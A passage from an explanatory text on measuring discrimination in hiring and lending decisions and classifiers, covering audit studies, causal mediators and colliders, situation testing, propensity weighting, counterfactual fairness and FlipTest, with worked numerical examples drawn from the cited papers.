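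The study of age by Neumark and colleagues shows how much the correction depends on finding qualifications that matter to employers. They sent about 7,000 applications from men aged either 29 to 31 or 64 to 66. In retail sales, employers called back 20.9 per cent of the younger men and 14.7 per cent of the older ones. With control variables the gap was 4.4 percentage points. The correction reduced it to 0.5, and they report that the evidence of discrimination "disappears completely". But hardly any of the skills they varied affected callbacks in retail, so the method had little information for estimating the correction. A rough 95 per cent interval around the corrected estimate runs from 8 points against older men to 7 in their favour, so it does not rule out the original gap. For security guards, the correction raised the estimated gap from 2.8 points to 5.8.

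### Whether a guess about spread is discrimination

Economists distinguish two reasons for treating a group worse. Taste-based discrimination comes from dislike, as when an employer would rather lose good staff than work with Black people. Statistical discrimination uses group membership to guess something the decision-maker cannot see, as when an employer assumes from a foreign name that the applicant speaks poor English. A matched pair cannot separate them, because both produce the same rejection.

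Some researchers have tried to separate them by adding information to the applications, since employers who know more should rely less on guesses. Neumark and Rich describe mixed results. In Canada, employers said in a survey that they treated names as a sign of possible language problems, yet evidence of good English often did not narrow the gap in callbacks. In an American rental study, the gap varied with the information provided and the neighbourhood's racial make-up in ways that fit statistical discrimination.

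The distinction matters little in law. Neumark and Rich note that both kinds of discrimination are illegal in the United States and appear to be illegal in the European Union. American regulations require employers to judge people by their "individual capacities" and not by characteristics generally attributed to their group.

This suggests a reply to Heckman and Siegelman. Suppose an employer sees only the résumé and interviews anyone with at least a 12 per cent chance of being good enough. At a visible quality of 0, an applicant from the group with the wider spread has a 15.9 per cent chance and gets an interview, while one from the group with the narrower spread has a 10.6 per cent chance and does not. The employer dislikes nobody and believes that the groups are equally good on average. But he has rejected the second applicant because of how much other members of that applicant's group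 vary, and would have interviewed the same person as a member of the other group. A test that classifies this as discrimination does not seem mistaken.

Neumark calls this "second-moment" statistical discrimination, after the statistical term for a measure of spread, and gives two reasons for removing it from the estimate. As far as he knows, legal scholars have not treated assumptions about spread as discriminatory. He also thinks the experiment produces the resulting gap, because researchers send applications from a narrow range of quality, while real applicants vary much more.

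His second reason is persuasive for measuring discrimination across a whole labour market, but much weaker in an individual complaint. If the complainant's own record has a visible quality of 0, that is the right level at which to test, and it does not help her that the employer would have favoured her group among stronger candidates. The legal silence is also a weak defence, because the American rule is broad enough to cover a group's spread as well as its average.

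The reply does not work when the employer can see the quality that the researcher cannot. In an interview, for example, an employer may notice that one tester is more articulate and apply the same standard to both. If articulacy varies more in one group, the two groups' success rates will differ even though the employer has not had to guess. The test then finds discrimination where there is none, as Heckman warned.

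### How far the critique reaches classifiers

A fixed rule, such as the points program from earlier sections, calculates a score from the fields it receives without estimating any unseen qualities. In a synthetic pair, no hidden quality can vary more in one version than in the other, so unequal spread cannot produce a false finding.

A trained classifier may still reflect an assumption about spread. Suppose a lender trains a flexible model to predict repayment, with sex as one of the inputs. If women with similar records differed less from one another than men did in the training data, the model might give women with weak records a lower chance of repaying than men with the same records, and women with strong records a higher one. A flip test would measure these differences correctly, because they are real differences in how the model treats the sex entry, whatever their cause.

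A language model that reads a whole résumé may behave more like a human employer. It could treat a name as evidence about something the résumé does not mention, such as fluency in English, and assume that the average or spread of fluency differs between groups. The difference in its decisions would again be real, but results from weak résumés might not hold for strong ones.

The critique applies more strongly to matched records of past human decisions. A loan officer may have met the applicants and learned things that are not in the file. If those things vary more among men than among women, men and women with identical records will have different refusal rates even if the officer applied the same standard to everyone.

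For both fixed rules and language models, the quality of the base profiles decides whether a gap in scores crosses the threshold, as with the points program's bonus for men. It can even determine which group appears to lose. Suppose another program gives women four points for each year of experience, and gives men three points for each year plus a flat ten. Men are ahead below ten years of experience and women are ahead above it:

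| Job | Points needed | Experience | Woman's score | Man's score | Who gets an interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 20 | 4 years | 16 | 22 | Only the man |
| Senior | 50 | 13 years | 52 | 49 | Only the woman |

A tester who used only junior profiles would report discrimination against women, and one who used only senior profiles would report discrimination against men. Both findings would be correct for the profiles tested. Testers can detect this reversal by building base profiles at several levels of quality and reporting the results for each level separately, along with the share of applications that succeeded. If nearly all succeeded or nearly all failed, the tester learns little about applicants near the threshold, whose decisions are the easiest to change.

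## Why a difference between matched people is not yet an effect

A tester may find plenty of close matches in a file of past decisions, and a difference far too large for chance, yet still not know what caused it. The tester has measured

P(refused | protected, x) − P(refused | unprotected, x),

which is the refusal rate among members of the protected group with record *x*, minus the rate among other people with the same record. This difference is an association. It compares two sets of people as they are, whereas a discrimination claim asks what would have happened to someone if the protected attribute had been different. Zhang and Wu (2017), in *Anti-discrimination learning*, call it the golden rule of causal analysis that no purely statistical method can establish a causal claim.

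Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, illustrates the difference with a parole model that predicts which prisoners will avoid another conviction. Anyone with the records can calculate how many of those prisoners did. The share who would avoid one if the parole board released everyone is a different number, and to find it, the board would have to release everyone or have a good causal model of crime.

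In a causal graph for a loan decision, sex may affect income, which in turn affects the decision. Income is then a mediator. There may also be an arrow straight from sex to the decision. The direct effect of sex includes only that arrow, while the total effect includes every path from sex to the decision, including the one through income. If the classifier does not use sex, that arrow is absent and the direct effect is zero, but the total effect may still be large.

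A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. Zhang and Wu assume that no other recorded attribute causes the protected attribute and that the unrecorded causes of each attribute are independent of one another. They show that, under these assumptions, the difference between the two groups before any matching equals the total effect. A tester who matches people is therefore usually trying to separate the direct effect from the total effect.

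### A gap without unequal treatment

Zhang and Wu give an example of a university that admits students by major and test score and ignores sex:

| Test score | Major | Women applying | Men applying | Admission rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Computer science | 450 | 150 | 20% |
| Low | Electrical engineering | 150 | 450 | 40% |
| High | Computer science | 300 | 100 | 50% |
| High | Electrical engineering | 100 | 300 | 70% |

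A tester who matches applicants on test score, which seems the obvious choice, will find that the university admits 25 per cent of the low-scoring women and 35 per cent of the low-scoring men. Among high scorers, it admits 55 per cent of the women and 65 per cent of the men. The university looks biased at both levels because most of the women applied for computer science, which admits a smaller share of its applicants. If the tester also matches on major, the gap disappears. Matching on major alone would have been enough, since the university admits 32 per cent of each sex in computer science and 52 per cent in electrical engineering. The test score explains none of the gap because the men's and women's scores are equally good.

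In 1973, men had a higher overall admission rate than women to graduate programs at the University of California, Berkeley. Individual departments, however, showed no bias or a slight bias in favour of women, who tended to apply to the more competitive departments. *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015), a paper on a tool for finding such patterns, calls the department a confounder. "Mediator" is more accurate, because an applicant's sex comes before the choice of department and may influence it.

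Any part of a gap that comes through a mediator is an effect of sex, unlike any part due to a confounder. If sex influenced the choice of major in Zhang and Wu's example, the ten-point gap is a real effect of sex, but it is the wrong measure of how the admissions office treats women who apply for the same major as men.

### No gap, although sex costs women loans

The opposite error occurs when the tester matches on something that sex has already changed. Suppose that, at the bank that approves everyone who earns at least $50,000, 60 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants earn that much. Suppose also that the women would have earned as much as the men if they had been men. A tester who matches exactly on salary will find no gap in approvals. The direct effect of sex on approval is zero, but the total effect is 30 percentage points.

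A woman who earns $45,000 but would have earned $52,000 as a man is in the same position as the earlier woman with four missing years of experience. Alvarez and Ruggieri would compare her with men who earn about $52,000, as the next section explains.

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, give a simple example in which every man has a high salary, every woman has a low one, and a bank makes large loans only to people with high salaries. A woman who asks for a large loan is refused, but would have got it if she were a man. They conclude that the system is unfair if the bank is not allowed to use salary and fair if it is. The data cannot show whether the bank is allowed to use it.

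### Matched people from a screened pool

Records can also match because someone has already selected the people in them. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to a company at each skill level from 1 to 10. The recruiter hires men at level 6 or above, but women only at level 8 or above. Some years later, a tester examines promotions using a file that lists each employee's job, qualifications and length of service, but not their skill. All the employees match on the listed attributes, but the manager who decides on promotions also knows how skilled they are.

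| Skill the manager requires | Women promoted | Men promoted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for everyone | 3 in 3 | 3 in 5 | Women ahead by 40 points |
| 9 for women, 8 for men | 2 in 3 | 3 in 5 | Women ahead by 7 points |

In the first row, the manager treats everyone alike but seems to favour women. In the second, the manager holds women to a higher standard, and they still do slightly better than men. A classifier that decided from the file alone would treat matched men and women equally. But the women's average skill is 9 and the men's is 8, so it would give better-qualified women the same chance as the men.

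Sex was unrelated to skill among the applicants, but the two are related among the employees because the recruiter used both to decide whom to hire. This makes being hired a collider, an attribute with two arrows pointing into it in a causal graph. Zhang and Wu explain that, in general, holding a mediator or a confounder fixed blocks the path that runs through it, but holding a collider fixed opens a path that was closed. A file that contains only employees holds "hired" fixed.

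Matching more closely on the recorded attributes would not help, because the screening happened before the file began. The tester would need the skill levels or the recruiter's records. A file of loan applications has the same weakness if branch staff discouraged some people from applying.

### What each match measures

Several paths may run from the protected attribute to a decision, and the law may treat them differently. In *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) consider a lender and three ways race can affect its decisions. The effect along the direct path from race to the decision is direct discrimination. The effect through postcode is indirect discrimination, assuming the lender cannot justify using postcodes. The effect through income is explainable, because it is reasonable to refuse a loan to someone who earns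 too little.

Suppose the approval rate starts at 20 per cent and rises by 40 points for a high income, 20 points for a favoured postcode and 5 points for being white. Among Black applicants, 40 per cent have high incomes and 30 per cent live in favoured postcodes. Among white applicants the figures are 60 and 80 per cent. Within each group, income and postcode are unrelated. The lender then approves 42 per cent of Black applicants and 65 per cent of white ones, and what a tester finds depends on the match:

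| Match on | Gap | What makes up the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 points | Direct 5, postcode 10, income 8 |
| Income | 15 points | Direct 5, postcode 10 |
| Postcode | 13 points | Direct 5, income 8 |
| Income and postcode | 5 points | Direct 5 |

Matching on a mediator excludes its path from the measured gap. Without that matching, the gap combines that path with the others, so a single number includes both a lawful reason for refusing people and an unlawful one. The 13-point gap is the least useful because it includes the income path, which the lender can justify, and leaves out the postcode path, which it cannot.

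No match isolates the postcode path. Zhang and colleagues calculate it by giving Black applicants the white applicants' distribution of postcodes and leaving everything else as it was:

Σ P(approved | Black, z, i) × (P(z | white) − P(z | Black)) × P(i | Black),

where the sum covers every combination of postcode *z* and income *i*. The result here is 0.20 × (0.80 − 0.30), or 10 points. Subtracting the last gap in the table from the 15-point gap gives the same answer, but only because this lender's percentages simply add up.

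Zhang and colleagues show that the effects along different paths need not add up to the total effect. Suppose another lender ignores race and approves only people who have both a high income and a favoured postcode. It approves 12 per cent of the Black applicants and 48 per cent of the white ones, a gap of 36 points. Changing only the postcodes would raise the Black approval rate by 20 points, and changing only the incomes would raise it by 6. The other 10 points appear only when both change, so it is not obvious how much of the gap the lender can justify.

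### When to leave a path out

Leaving a path out of the comparison is right when it runs through a genuine requirement of the job or loan. If a delivery company needs drivers with a licence, a tester should compare licensed women with licensed men. Fewer women than men may hold a licence, but nobody can do the work without one, and the company would not have hired an unlicensed man either. Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues (2015), in *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination*, treat genuine requirements as a legal concept separate from direct and indirect discrimination. They search for all three with random walks through a causal network built from past decisions. Zhang and Wu object that such a network is impractical for data with many attributes and values, and that it is unclear how the number of walks relates to a meaningful measure such as a difference in acceptance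 rates.

Chockler and Halpern want a regulator to decide which attributes a bank may use even though they are related to sex or race. The bank would have to show a business necessity, for instance that its lending decisions would be so bad without salary data that it would stop lending. In a harder case they cite, a state government hiring budget analysts prefers graduates of prestigious universities because such graduates have done best in the past. This preference disproportionately excludes African-American applicants and would need a strong justification.

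It should also matter who created the difference. If an employer gave women less valuable assignments and now bases promotions on assignments, matching women and men on assignments lets the employer use its earlier discrimination to excuse the later decision. The same match would be easier to defend for a new employer that had no part in that discrimination.

In Chockler and Halpern's proposal, a regulator first decides which attributes are allowed. A system is then fair if changing the sensitive attributes never changes a decision while the allowed ones stay fixed. Everything else may change along with the sensitive attributes. The condition has to hold for every applicant, not just on average. The regulator can't check every possible applicant but can test a large sample of real ones. Each check is quick because there are few sensitive attributes and each has few values. Chockler and Halpern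 do not try the proposal on a real system.

Chockler and Halpern show that allowing more attributes can make a system fail a test it would otherwise pass. They imagine a bank that approves anyone who has a high salary or is not impulsive. All the men have high salaries and are impulsive, while all the women have low salaries and are not impulsive. The bank approves everybody, so it passes if the regulator allows no attributes. If the regulator allows salary, the test keeps a woman's salary low while changing her sex, which makes her impulsive, and the bank refuses her. The system now fails because of how it would treat a low-paid man, even though every man in the example has a high salary.

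### Proxies

A proxy is an attribute that carries information about the protected attribute and that a classifier can use in its place. Tschantz found no agreed definition of the term. Some writers call postcode a proxy for race because the two are correlated, while others use the word only when the model uses the postcode. The correlation shows only that a classifier could discriminate in this way, so a tester also has to find out whether the attribute changes the classifier's decisions.

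Other definitions count only attributes that the protected one causes. Chockler and Halpern consider this too narrow, because the religion of an applicant's parents is a good proxy for the applicant's own but is a cause of it, not an effect. They also describe a bank that works out from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion affects which holidays people celebrate in real life, but the bank's program treats the holidays as a separate input, so they stay the same when a tester changes the entry for religion.

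Synthetic pairs often miss proxies for this reason. Tramèr and colleagues discuss the office retailer Staples, which often gave online discounts to customers within about 20 miles of a competitor's store. Low-income customers generally lived farther away and so paid more. If a tester had invented a rich customer and a poor one at the same address, both would have seen the same price. The test would reveal the difference only if the tester gave the two customers addresses typical of their incomes.

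Chockler and Halpern propose looking for proxies by checking whether the disallowed inputs help predict the protected attribute, both alone and together with the allowed ones. The second check is necessary because an input that is uninformative alone can be informative when combined with an allowed one. Suppose half of the men and half of the women own a pet. Among women, pet ownership is unrelated to salary, but all the well-paid men own a pet and none of the badly paid men do. Pet ownership alone reveals nothing about sex, but any badly paid applicant with a pet must be a woman.

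An allowed attribute can also contain a proxy. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a bank converts salaries into its own units and changes the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women. A salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321, so the program can decide entirely by sex. The regulator therefore has to know how the bank calculates each input, as well as the input's name.

### Choosing matches with a causal network

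Some repairs still compare existing people but use causal information to choose or weight them. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, start from a causal network, which an algorithm can learn from the data. As Zhang and Wu describe the method, it matches people only on the direct causes of the decision, leaving out the protected attribute. Any other attribute affects the decision only through these direct causes, if at all.

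They illustrate this with university applicants, of whom these are four:

| Applicant | Sex | Major | Score | Height | Weight | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Female | Computer science | B | Low | Low | Rejected |
| 2 | Male | Computer science | B | High | High | Admitted |
| 3 | Female | Computer science | A | Low | Low | Rejected |
| 4 | Male | Electrical engineering | B | Low | Low | Rejected |

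If we match on every attribute except sex, applicants 3 and 4 are closest to applicant 1, because each differs from her in one attribute and applicant 2 differs in two. But those two are height and weight, which do not affect admission. Applicant 2 therefore matches her exactly on every attribute that affects admission, and the university admitted him.

The method also uses the network to weight each remaining difference. For each direct cause, it estimates how much the chance of admission would change if that attribute moved from one person's value to the other's while the rest stayed the same. It multiplies this change by the ordinary scaled difference between the values and adds up the results. In the full example, half of the computer science applicants with an A got in, as did half of those with a B, but none of those with a C did. The method therefore treats A and B as closer together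 than B and C, although each pair is one grade apart.

This would correct the odd weighting in the earlier loan example, where a different loan purpose counted as much as an $80,000 difference in income. If the purpose does not affect the bank's decisions, the matching ignores it, and the man who wanted money for home repairs becomes an exact match for the woman who wanted a car.

Zhang and colleagues report good accuracy and efficiency, but they tested the method on only one real dataset, which is weak evidence that it works in general. The method also tests only for direct discrimination. In the earlier example of a bank that refuses everyone in one postcode, it would match applicants on postcode and find no difference, so a tester who wanted to detect redlining would have to measure the effect through postcode separately. The result also depends on the causal network, since a missing arrow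 can leave out an attribute that should have been used for matching.

### Weighting by propensity score

Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, keep the nearest neighbours but count some of them more heavily than others. They first estimate each person's propensity score, which is the probability that someone with those attributes belongs to the protected group. If a man has a score of *e*, he receives the weight

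e/(1 − e).

A man whose record is as typical of women as of men has a score of 0.5 and counts once, while a man with a score of 0.8 counts four times. This weighting is meant to make the men as a group resemble the women on the chosen attributes, so that those attributes can no longer explain a difference in decisions.

In their worked example, a woman has received an unfavourable decision. Her 15 nearest neighbours are seven women, of whom four were refused, and eight men, of whom three were. The unweighted difference is 4/7 − 3/8, or 0.196. If the three refused men have scores of 0.5, the result depends on the scores of the five successful men:

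| Score of the successful men | Weight of each | Men's weighted refusal rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3/8 | 0.196 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3/23 | 0.441 |
| 0 | 0 | 3/3 | −0.429 |

With scores of 0.8, the difference more than doubles because men with records typical of women succeeded. With scores of 0, the successful men drop out of the comparison, and the woman's group appears to be favoured. That conclusion rests on only three men, so a tester should report how many people account for most of the weight.

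Qureshi and colleagues tried the method on US census data, treating an income above $50,000 as the favourable decision. Weighting generally reduced the measured discrimination against women. It still averaged 20.2 per cent for women who were not living with a husband, while married women were slightly favoured, by 1.2 per cent. In a second dataset, of 1,994 American communities, weighting increased the measured discrimination against those with a Black majority. But the outcome treated as a decision there is whether a community has a low rate of violent crime. Nobody decides that, so it is hard to see what discrimination would mean.

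In a further experiment they made three altered copies of the census data, each with 80 per cent of one group's favourable outcomes changed to unfavourable ones. The groups were divorced people in the first copy, clerical workers in the second and people with bachelor's degrees in the third. They count marital status and occupation as confounders, but not education. In the first two copies, the unweighted measure hardly changed and the weighted one fell, especially among people with high propensity scores. In the third, the difference between the two measures stayed about the same. They conclude that the method correctly attributes the changes to marital status and occupation rather than sex.

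If an employer underpaid divorced staff, and more of its women than its men were divorced, the policy could legally be indirect discrimination against women. The method would treat the resulting pay gap as explained and remove it from the result. Qureshi and colleagues select attributes that correlate with both sex and the decision, but confounders and mediators can both do this. Occupation and working hours are more plausibly mediators, because sex may affect them but they do not affect sex. An expert makes the final selection, and so has to make this causal judgement.

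Matching on every available attribute can also mislead. Zhang and Wu warn that propensity scores can increase bias, and that detecting this requires knowing the causal structure. Including a collider, for example, can introduce bias. Too many attributes can also predict sex almost perfectly, leaving no men similar enough to match with the women.

### Causes missing from the file

Neither method can adjust for something that nobody recorded. Suppose a bank refuses 10 per cent of applicants who grew up in its home region, where it knows the schools and employers, and 60 per cent of those from elsewhere. Where people grow up also influences their religion. Among applicants with matching records, 60 per cent of the religious majority and 20 per cent of the religious minority come from the home region. The bank therefore refuses 30 per cent of the majority and 50 per cent of the minority, even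 though it never considers religion. If the data omit where applicants grew up, the 20-point gap looks like direct discrimination.

The tester can at least calculate how strong a missing factor would have to be to explain the gap. In this example, coming from elsewhere raises the refusal rate by 50 points and is 40 points more common in the minority. Multiplying the two (0.5 × 0.4) gives the whole 20-point gap. A factor half as strong would explain only half of it. If the bank claims that something outside the file explains its decisions, it should be able to name a factor that differs enough between the groups, and affects decisions enough, to account for the gap.

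A hidden factor can bias the comparison even if it is unrelated to the protected attribute. Suppose women earn $5,000 less than equally skilled men, and a new employer ignores salary and sex and hires on skill, which the file omits. If a woman and a man both earn $50,000, the woman is more skilled, because she needed more skill to reach that salary. A tester who matches on salary will therefore find that the employer seems to favour women. Salary is often a mediator between sex and the outcome, but here it is a collider, because both sex and skill affect it.

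Zhang and Wu's framework assumes there are no such hidden common causes, and they list relaxing that assumption as future work. Huang's doctoral dissertation, *Achieving Causal Fairness in Recommendation* (2023), develops an analysis that uses several causes of the outcome to deal with hidden confounding.

Even a complete file may not be enough to separate the paths. Suppose race affects education, which in turn affects both income and postcode. To measure only the postcode path, the tester would have to know where Black applicants would live if they had the education they would have had as white people, but incomes that still reflected their actual education. This requires two values of education for the same person, and no record contains both. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Avin and others that the data cannot identify the effect of a path in such cases, but show that one can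 always calculate the direct effect under their own assumptions. Wu (2020), in *Achieving Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, instead calculates bounds on the path's effect, the lowest and highest values that the data allow. If the bounds run from 2 to 12 points, the tester can conclude that the path puts the group at a disadvantage, but not by how much. If they run from −3 to 12, the tester cannot conclude that the path puts the group at a disadvantage.

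## Comparing with the person the complainant would have been

Clara applies for tenure at a university that considers only how many papers a candidate has published. She has 12, and the university turns her down. It also turns down Mike, who has 12, but gives tenure to Vincent, who has 18. Alvarez and Ruggieri use this example in *Mutatis Mutandis* to ask which man is the right comparator. If it is Mike, Clara has no case. But Clara is a mother, and they cite research showing that parenthood holds back women's academic careers more than men's. If she would have published about 18 papers as a man, the right comparator is Vincent.

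Mike is the ceteris paribus comparator from the first section. Vincent is a mutatis mutandis comparator, from the Latin for "with the necessary changes made", which means that his other attributes allow for what the protected attribute did to hers. To find such a person, the tester needs a function *g* that turns the complainant's record into the one she would have had in the other group. Someone from that group with record *x′* is then a suitable comparator if

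d(g(x, a), x′) ≤ ε,

where *x* and *a* are the complainant's other attributes and her protected attribute, *d* is an ordinary distance and ε is the largest distance the tester will accept. If the protected attribute had no effect on the rest of the record, *g* changes nothing and the two kinds of comparator coincide.

The choice of comparator depends on *g*. Vincent is the right one only if motherhood reduced Clara's output by about six papers. If it reduced her output by two, her comparator is a man with 14 papers, and we can't tell from the example how the university would treat him.

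The new comparator is partly Alvarez and Ruggieri's answer to scholars who object to treating race as a cause that can be isolated, but they still find the old one useful for direct discrimination, or where nothing better is available. They contrast an orchestra that auditions musicians behind a screen with an employer who reads CVs without names. The orchestra hears only the playing, which should have nothing to do with sex. The employer still sees schools and extracurricular activities, which may well be linked to race or sex, so the case for adjusting the comparator is stronger there.

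### Calculating the other record

One way to obtain *g* is from a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable arises from its causes and from unobserved factors. The calculation has three steps, which the literature calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the unobserved factors from the person's actual record.
2. Change the protected attribute.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it, with the unobserved factors as they were.

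The result is the person's counterfactual. Alvarez and Ruggieri apply the method to the synthetic loan data that earlier sections mentioned. The bank approves an applicant if

salary + 5 × balance > 225,000.

The rule ignores sex, but the researchers built the data so that being a woman lowers both figures. With average penalties, their equations are

salary = U₁ − 15,000 if female,

balance = 0.3 × salary + U₂ − 1,200 if female,

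where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the unobserved factors. Suppose a woman earns $90,000 and has $25,000 in her account. Her *U*₁ must be 105,000, and her *U*₂ is 25,000 + 1,200 − 27,000 = −800. As a man she would earn $105,000 and have 0.3 × 105,000 − 800 = $30,700.

| | Salary | Balance | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | $90,000 | $25,000 | 215,000 | Refused |
| A man with her figures | $90,000 | $25,000 | 215,000 | Refused |
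| Her counterfactual | $105,000 | $30,700 | 258,500 | Approved |

Only $1,200 of the extra balance comes from the direct penalty. The other $4,500 is what she would have saved from the higher salary.

With these equations, changing sex adds 43,500 to any woman's score, so the comparison amounts to lowering the threshold for women to 181,500. A woman whose score is far below that gains nothing from the comparison. For example, the paper introduces its method with a woman who earns $35,000 and whose male counterfactual earns $50,796 and has $13,852 in the bank. His score is about 120,000, so the bank would refuse him too.

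In the full model the penalties vary from woman to woman, and a woman's record does not show how large hers were. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), which uses the same three steps, allows that more than one set of unobserved factors may fit a record. Assuming the average balance penalty for both women, the woman in the table would get the loan as a man if her salary penalty was more than $1,600, so the uncertainty hardly matters for her. For a woman with a score of 185,000, the salary penalty would have to be more than $13,600, which is close to the average, so the answer is little better than a guess.

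### Counterfactual situation testing

Alvarez and Ruggieri combine this calculation with the nearest-neighbour method. For each woman, they find the *k* women nearest to her and the *k* men nearest to her counterfactual, then compare the two groups' refusal rates using the interval from the section on repetition. Ordinary situation testing uses the same *k* women but the *k* men nearest to the woman herself.

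They ran both tests on all 1,712 women in the loan data. The bank approved about 39 per cent of the women and 61 per cent of the men. The tests flagged these numbers of women:

| Neighbours in each group | Ordinary test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55 | 288 |
| 50 | 84 | 342 |
| 250 | 204 | 534 |

With 15 neighbours, the counterfactual test flagged 288 of the women (16.8 per cent), including all 55 (3.2 per cent) whom the ordinary test flagged. If we count only statistically significant differences, the numbers fall to 272 and 44.

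For the other 233, the choice of men explains the result. The women in their comparison groups and the men the ordinary test selected had average figures that give a score of about 210,000, and the bank refused nearly all of these women and men. The men nearest to the counterfactuals had figures that give a score of about 240,000, and the bank refused fewer than one in 15 of them.

The 55 are harder to explain, because the rule ignores sex and exact matching would have flagged nobody. They are false alarms at a cut-off, like the one at the bank that approved everyone with an income of $50,000. The equations give men salaries only in multiples of $10,000, while almost every woman's salary falls in between, so hardly any woman can be matched with a man on the same salary. In the 55 cases, the groups of women had an average salary of $94,372 and an average balance of $26,093, which give a score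 of about 224,800. The men's averages were $96,182 and $26,347, which give about 227,900. The bank's threshold lies between the two scores.

Matching errors should also make the bank seem to favour some women. With 15 neighbours, the ordinary test found 45 such women, while the counterfactual test found none. Alvarez and Ruggieri think this casts further doubt on comparing people with equal records. It seems simpler to blame the matching for both the 55 and the 45, since a stricter limit on distance would probably have removed many of them.

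The counterfactual test has the same problem, because it also relies on real men, who may differ from the record they are meant to match. In one case the paper lists, the bank would approve a woman's male counterfactual but refused all 15 of the real men nearest to him.

### Counterfactual fairness

A tester who can run the classifier can avoid that mismatch by submitting the counterfactual record itself. This is the idea behind *Counterfactual Fairness*, in which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same, or equally likely, had the person belonged to another group:

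P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | x, a).

Here Ŷₐ(U) is the prediction for someone with unobserved factors *U* when the protected attribute is *a*. Both sides of the formula start from the person's actual record, so it compares her with herself. In the loan data, 376 women fail this test because the bank refused them but would have approved their counterfactuals.

A classifier can pass this test and fail a flip test. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars, because aggressive drivers tend to buy them and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them without asking about race. It can correct this only by taking race into account. Suppose that a driver's taste for red, on some scale, equals her aggression, plus 2 if she belongs to that race. A member with a taste of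 7 has an aggression of 5, and the corrected formula charges for 5. If she had not belonged to that race, her taste would have been 5 and she would have paid the same. A flip test changes her race but leaves her taste at 7, so the corrected formula charges her more and fails the test. The original formula passes the flip test but is counterfactually unfair. The corrected formula may still be hard to defend in court, because it openly uses race.

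Alvarez and Ruggieri regard their method as an extension of counterfactual fairness that adds a measure of uncertainty. In one version, they include the woman and her male counterfactual in their respective groups, making 16 in each. This version flagged 420 women, including all 376 who fail the counterfactual fairness test. They present the other 44 as evidence that a decision can be counterfactually fair and still discriminatory. For instance, the bank might refuse both the woman and her counterfactual but approve men slightly better off than he is.

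But the bank must have approved all 44 of these women. It approved every man in their comparison groups, including the counterfactuals, so any woman it refused would have been one of the 376. The test flagged the 44 because the bank refused about five of the 16 women in each group. That pattern may be worth investigating, but a woman who got her loan has little to complain about. Someone preparing an individual case should first check the decision the complainant received.

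### Pairs without a causal model

FlipTest, a method from Black and colleagues, finds each woman a male counterpart without requiring causal equations. It uses optimal transport, which pairs all the women with all the men at once and keeps the total distance between pairs as small as possible. Suppose three women earn $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, and three men earn $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000. A nearest-neighbour search would match the woman on $40,000 with the man on $40,000. With squared distances, optimal transport pairs her with the man on $50,000, because the total is smallest when every woman's counterpart earns $10,000 more than she does. If a bank requires an income of $45,000, she is the only one of the three whose counterpart gets a different decision. Black and colleagues call the set of such people a flipset.

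For large datasets they train a neural network to approximate the pairing, since the exact solution is slow to compute and varies considerably from sample to sample. They then look at the flipset in each direction. In their simulated hiring data, the model hired 27 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. Among 10,000 women, it rejected 715 whose male counterparts it hired, and hired 1,215 whose male counterparts it rejected. The 715 had shorter hair and more work experience than the average woman. The model was equalising the hiring rates by using hair length as a stand-in for sex, which disadvantaged short-haired women.

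Black and colleagues also compared FlipTest with counterfactual fairness on a survey of American law students. A model predicted who would finish the first year in the top half of the class. Replacing students' records with causal counterfactuals of another race changed 811 predictions, and FlipTest changed 835, all in the same direction. They call the results nearly identical. However, the two methods did not necessarily pick the same students, and those FlipTest picked tended to have higher grades and test scores.

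FlipTest adjusts for any difference between the groups, whatever its cause. If the women in a file earn less because they are younger, each will still get a better-paid counterpart. Black and colleagues accept that their test cannot show that sex caused a decision, and treat a flipset as a reason to investigate. They also discuss when it is fair to compare people with unequal records. In another simulation, a model classified people by their number of prior arrests, and FlipTest flagged 2,572 of the 10,000 people in the group with more arrests. They write that if arrests are a strong sign of future crime, it makes sense to compare people with similar numbers of arrests instead. Matching on a feature that had nothing to do with crime would be much harder to justify.

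### Real applicants and an invented rule

Alvarez and Ruggieri used the same law-school survey for their second experiment. The 21,790 applicants are real, but the researchers invented the admissions rule, which admits anyone for whom

0.6 × undergraduate grade average + 0.4 × admission test score > 20.8.

Despite the weights, the test score decides almost everything, because grades only go up to 4 and test scores up to 48. A full grade point is worth as much as 1.5 points on the test. The rule admits 505 people, or 2.3 per cent. With 15 neighbours in each group, the results were:

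| Protected attribute | Ordinary test | Counterfactual test | Refused, but counterfactual admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 33 | 256 | 231 |
| Sex | 77 | 78 | 56 |

For race, the counterfactual test again finds many more cases. For sex, it finds only one more case overall and fewer statistically significant ones, 43 against 57. When Alvarez and Ruggieri reran the comparison with 25 neighbours for *Mutatis Mutandis*, the ordinary test found 117 cases and the counterfactual test found 106. The counterfactual test adds little for sex because the causal model, taken from *Counterfactual Fairness*, estimates that sex has a very weak effect on grades and test scores. A woman's counterfactual is therefore almost identical to her, and both tests compare her with nearly the same men. The number of extra cases thus depends mainly on how large an effect the causal model assigns to the protected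 attribute.

### Race and sex together

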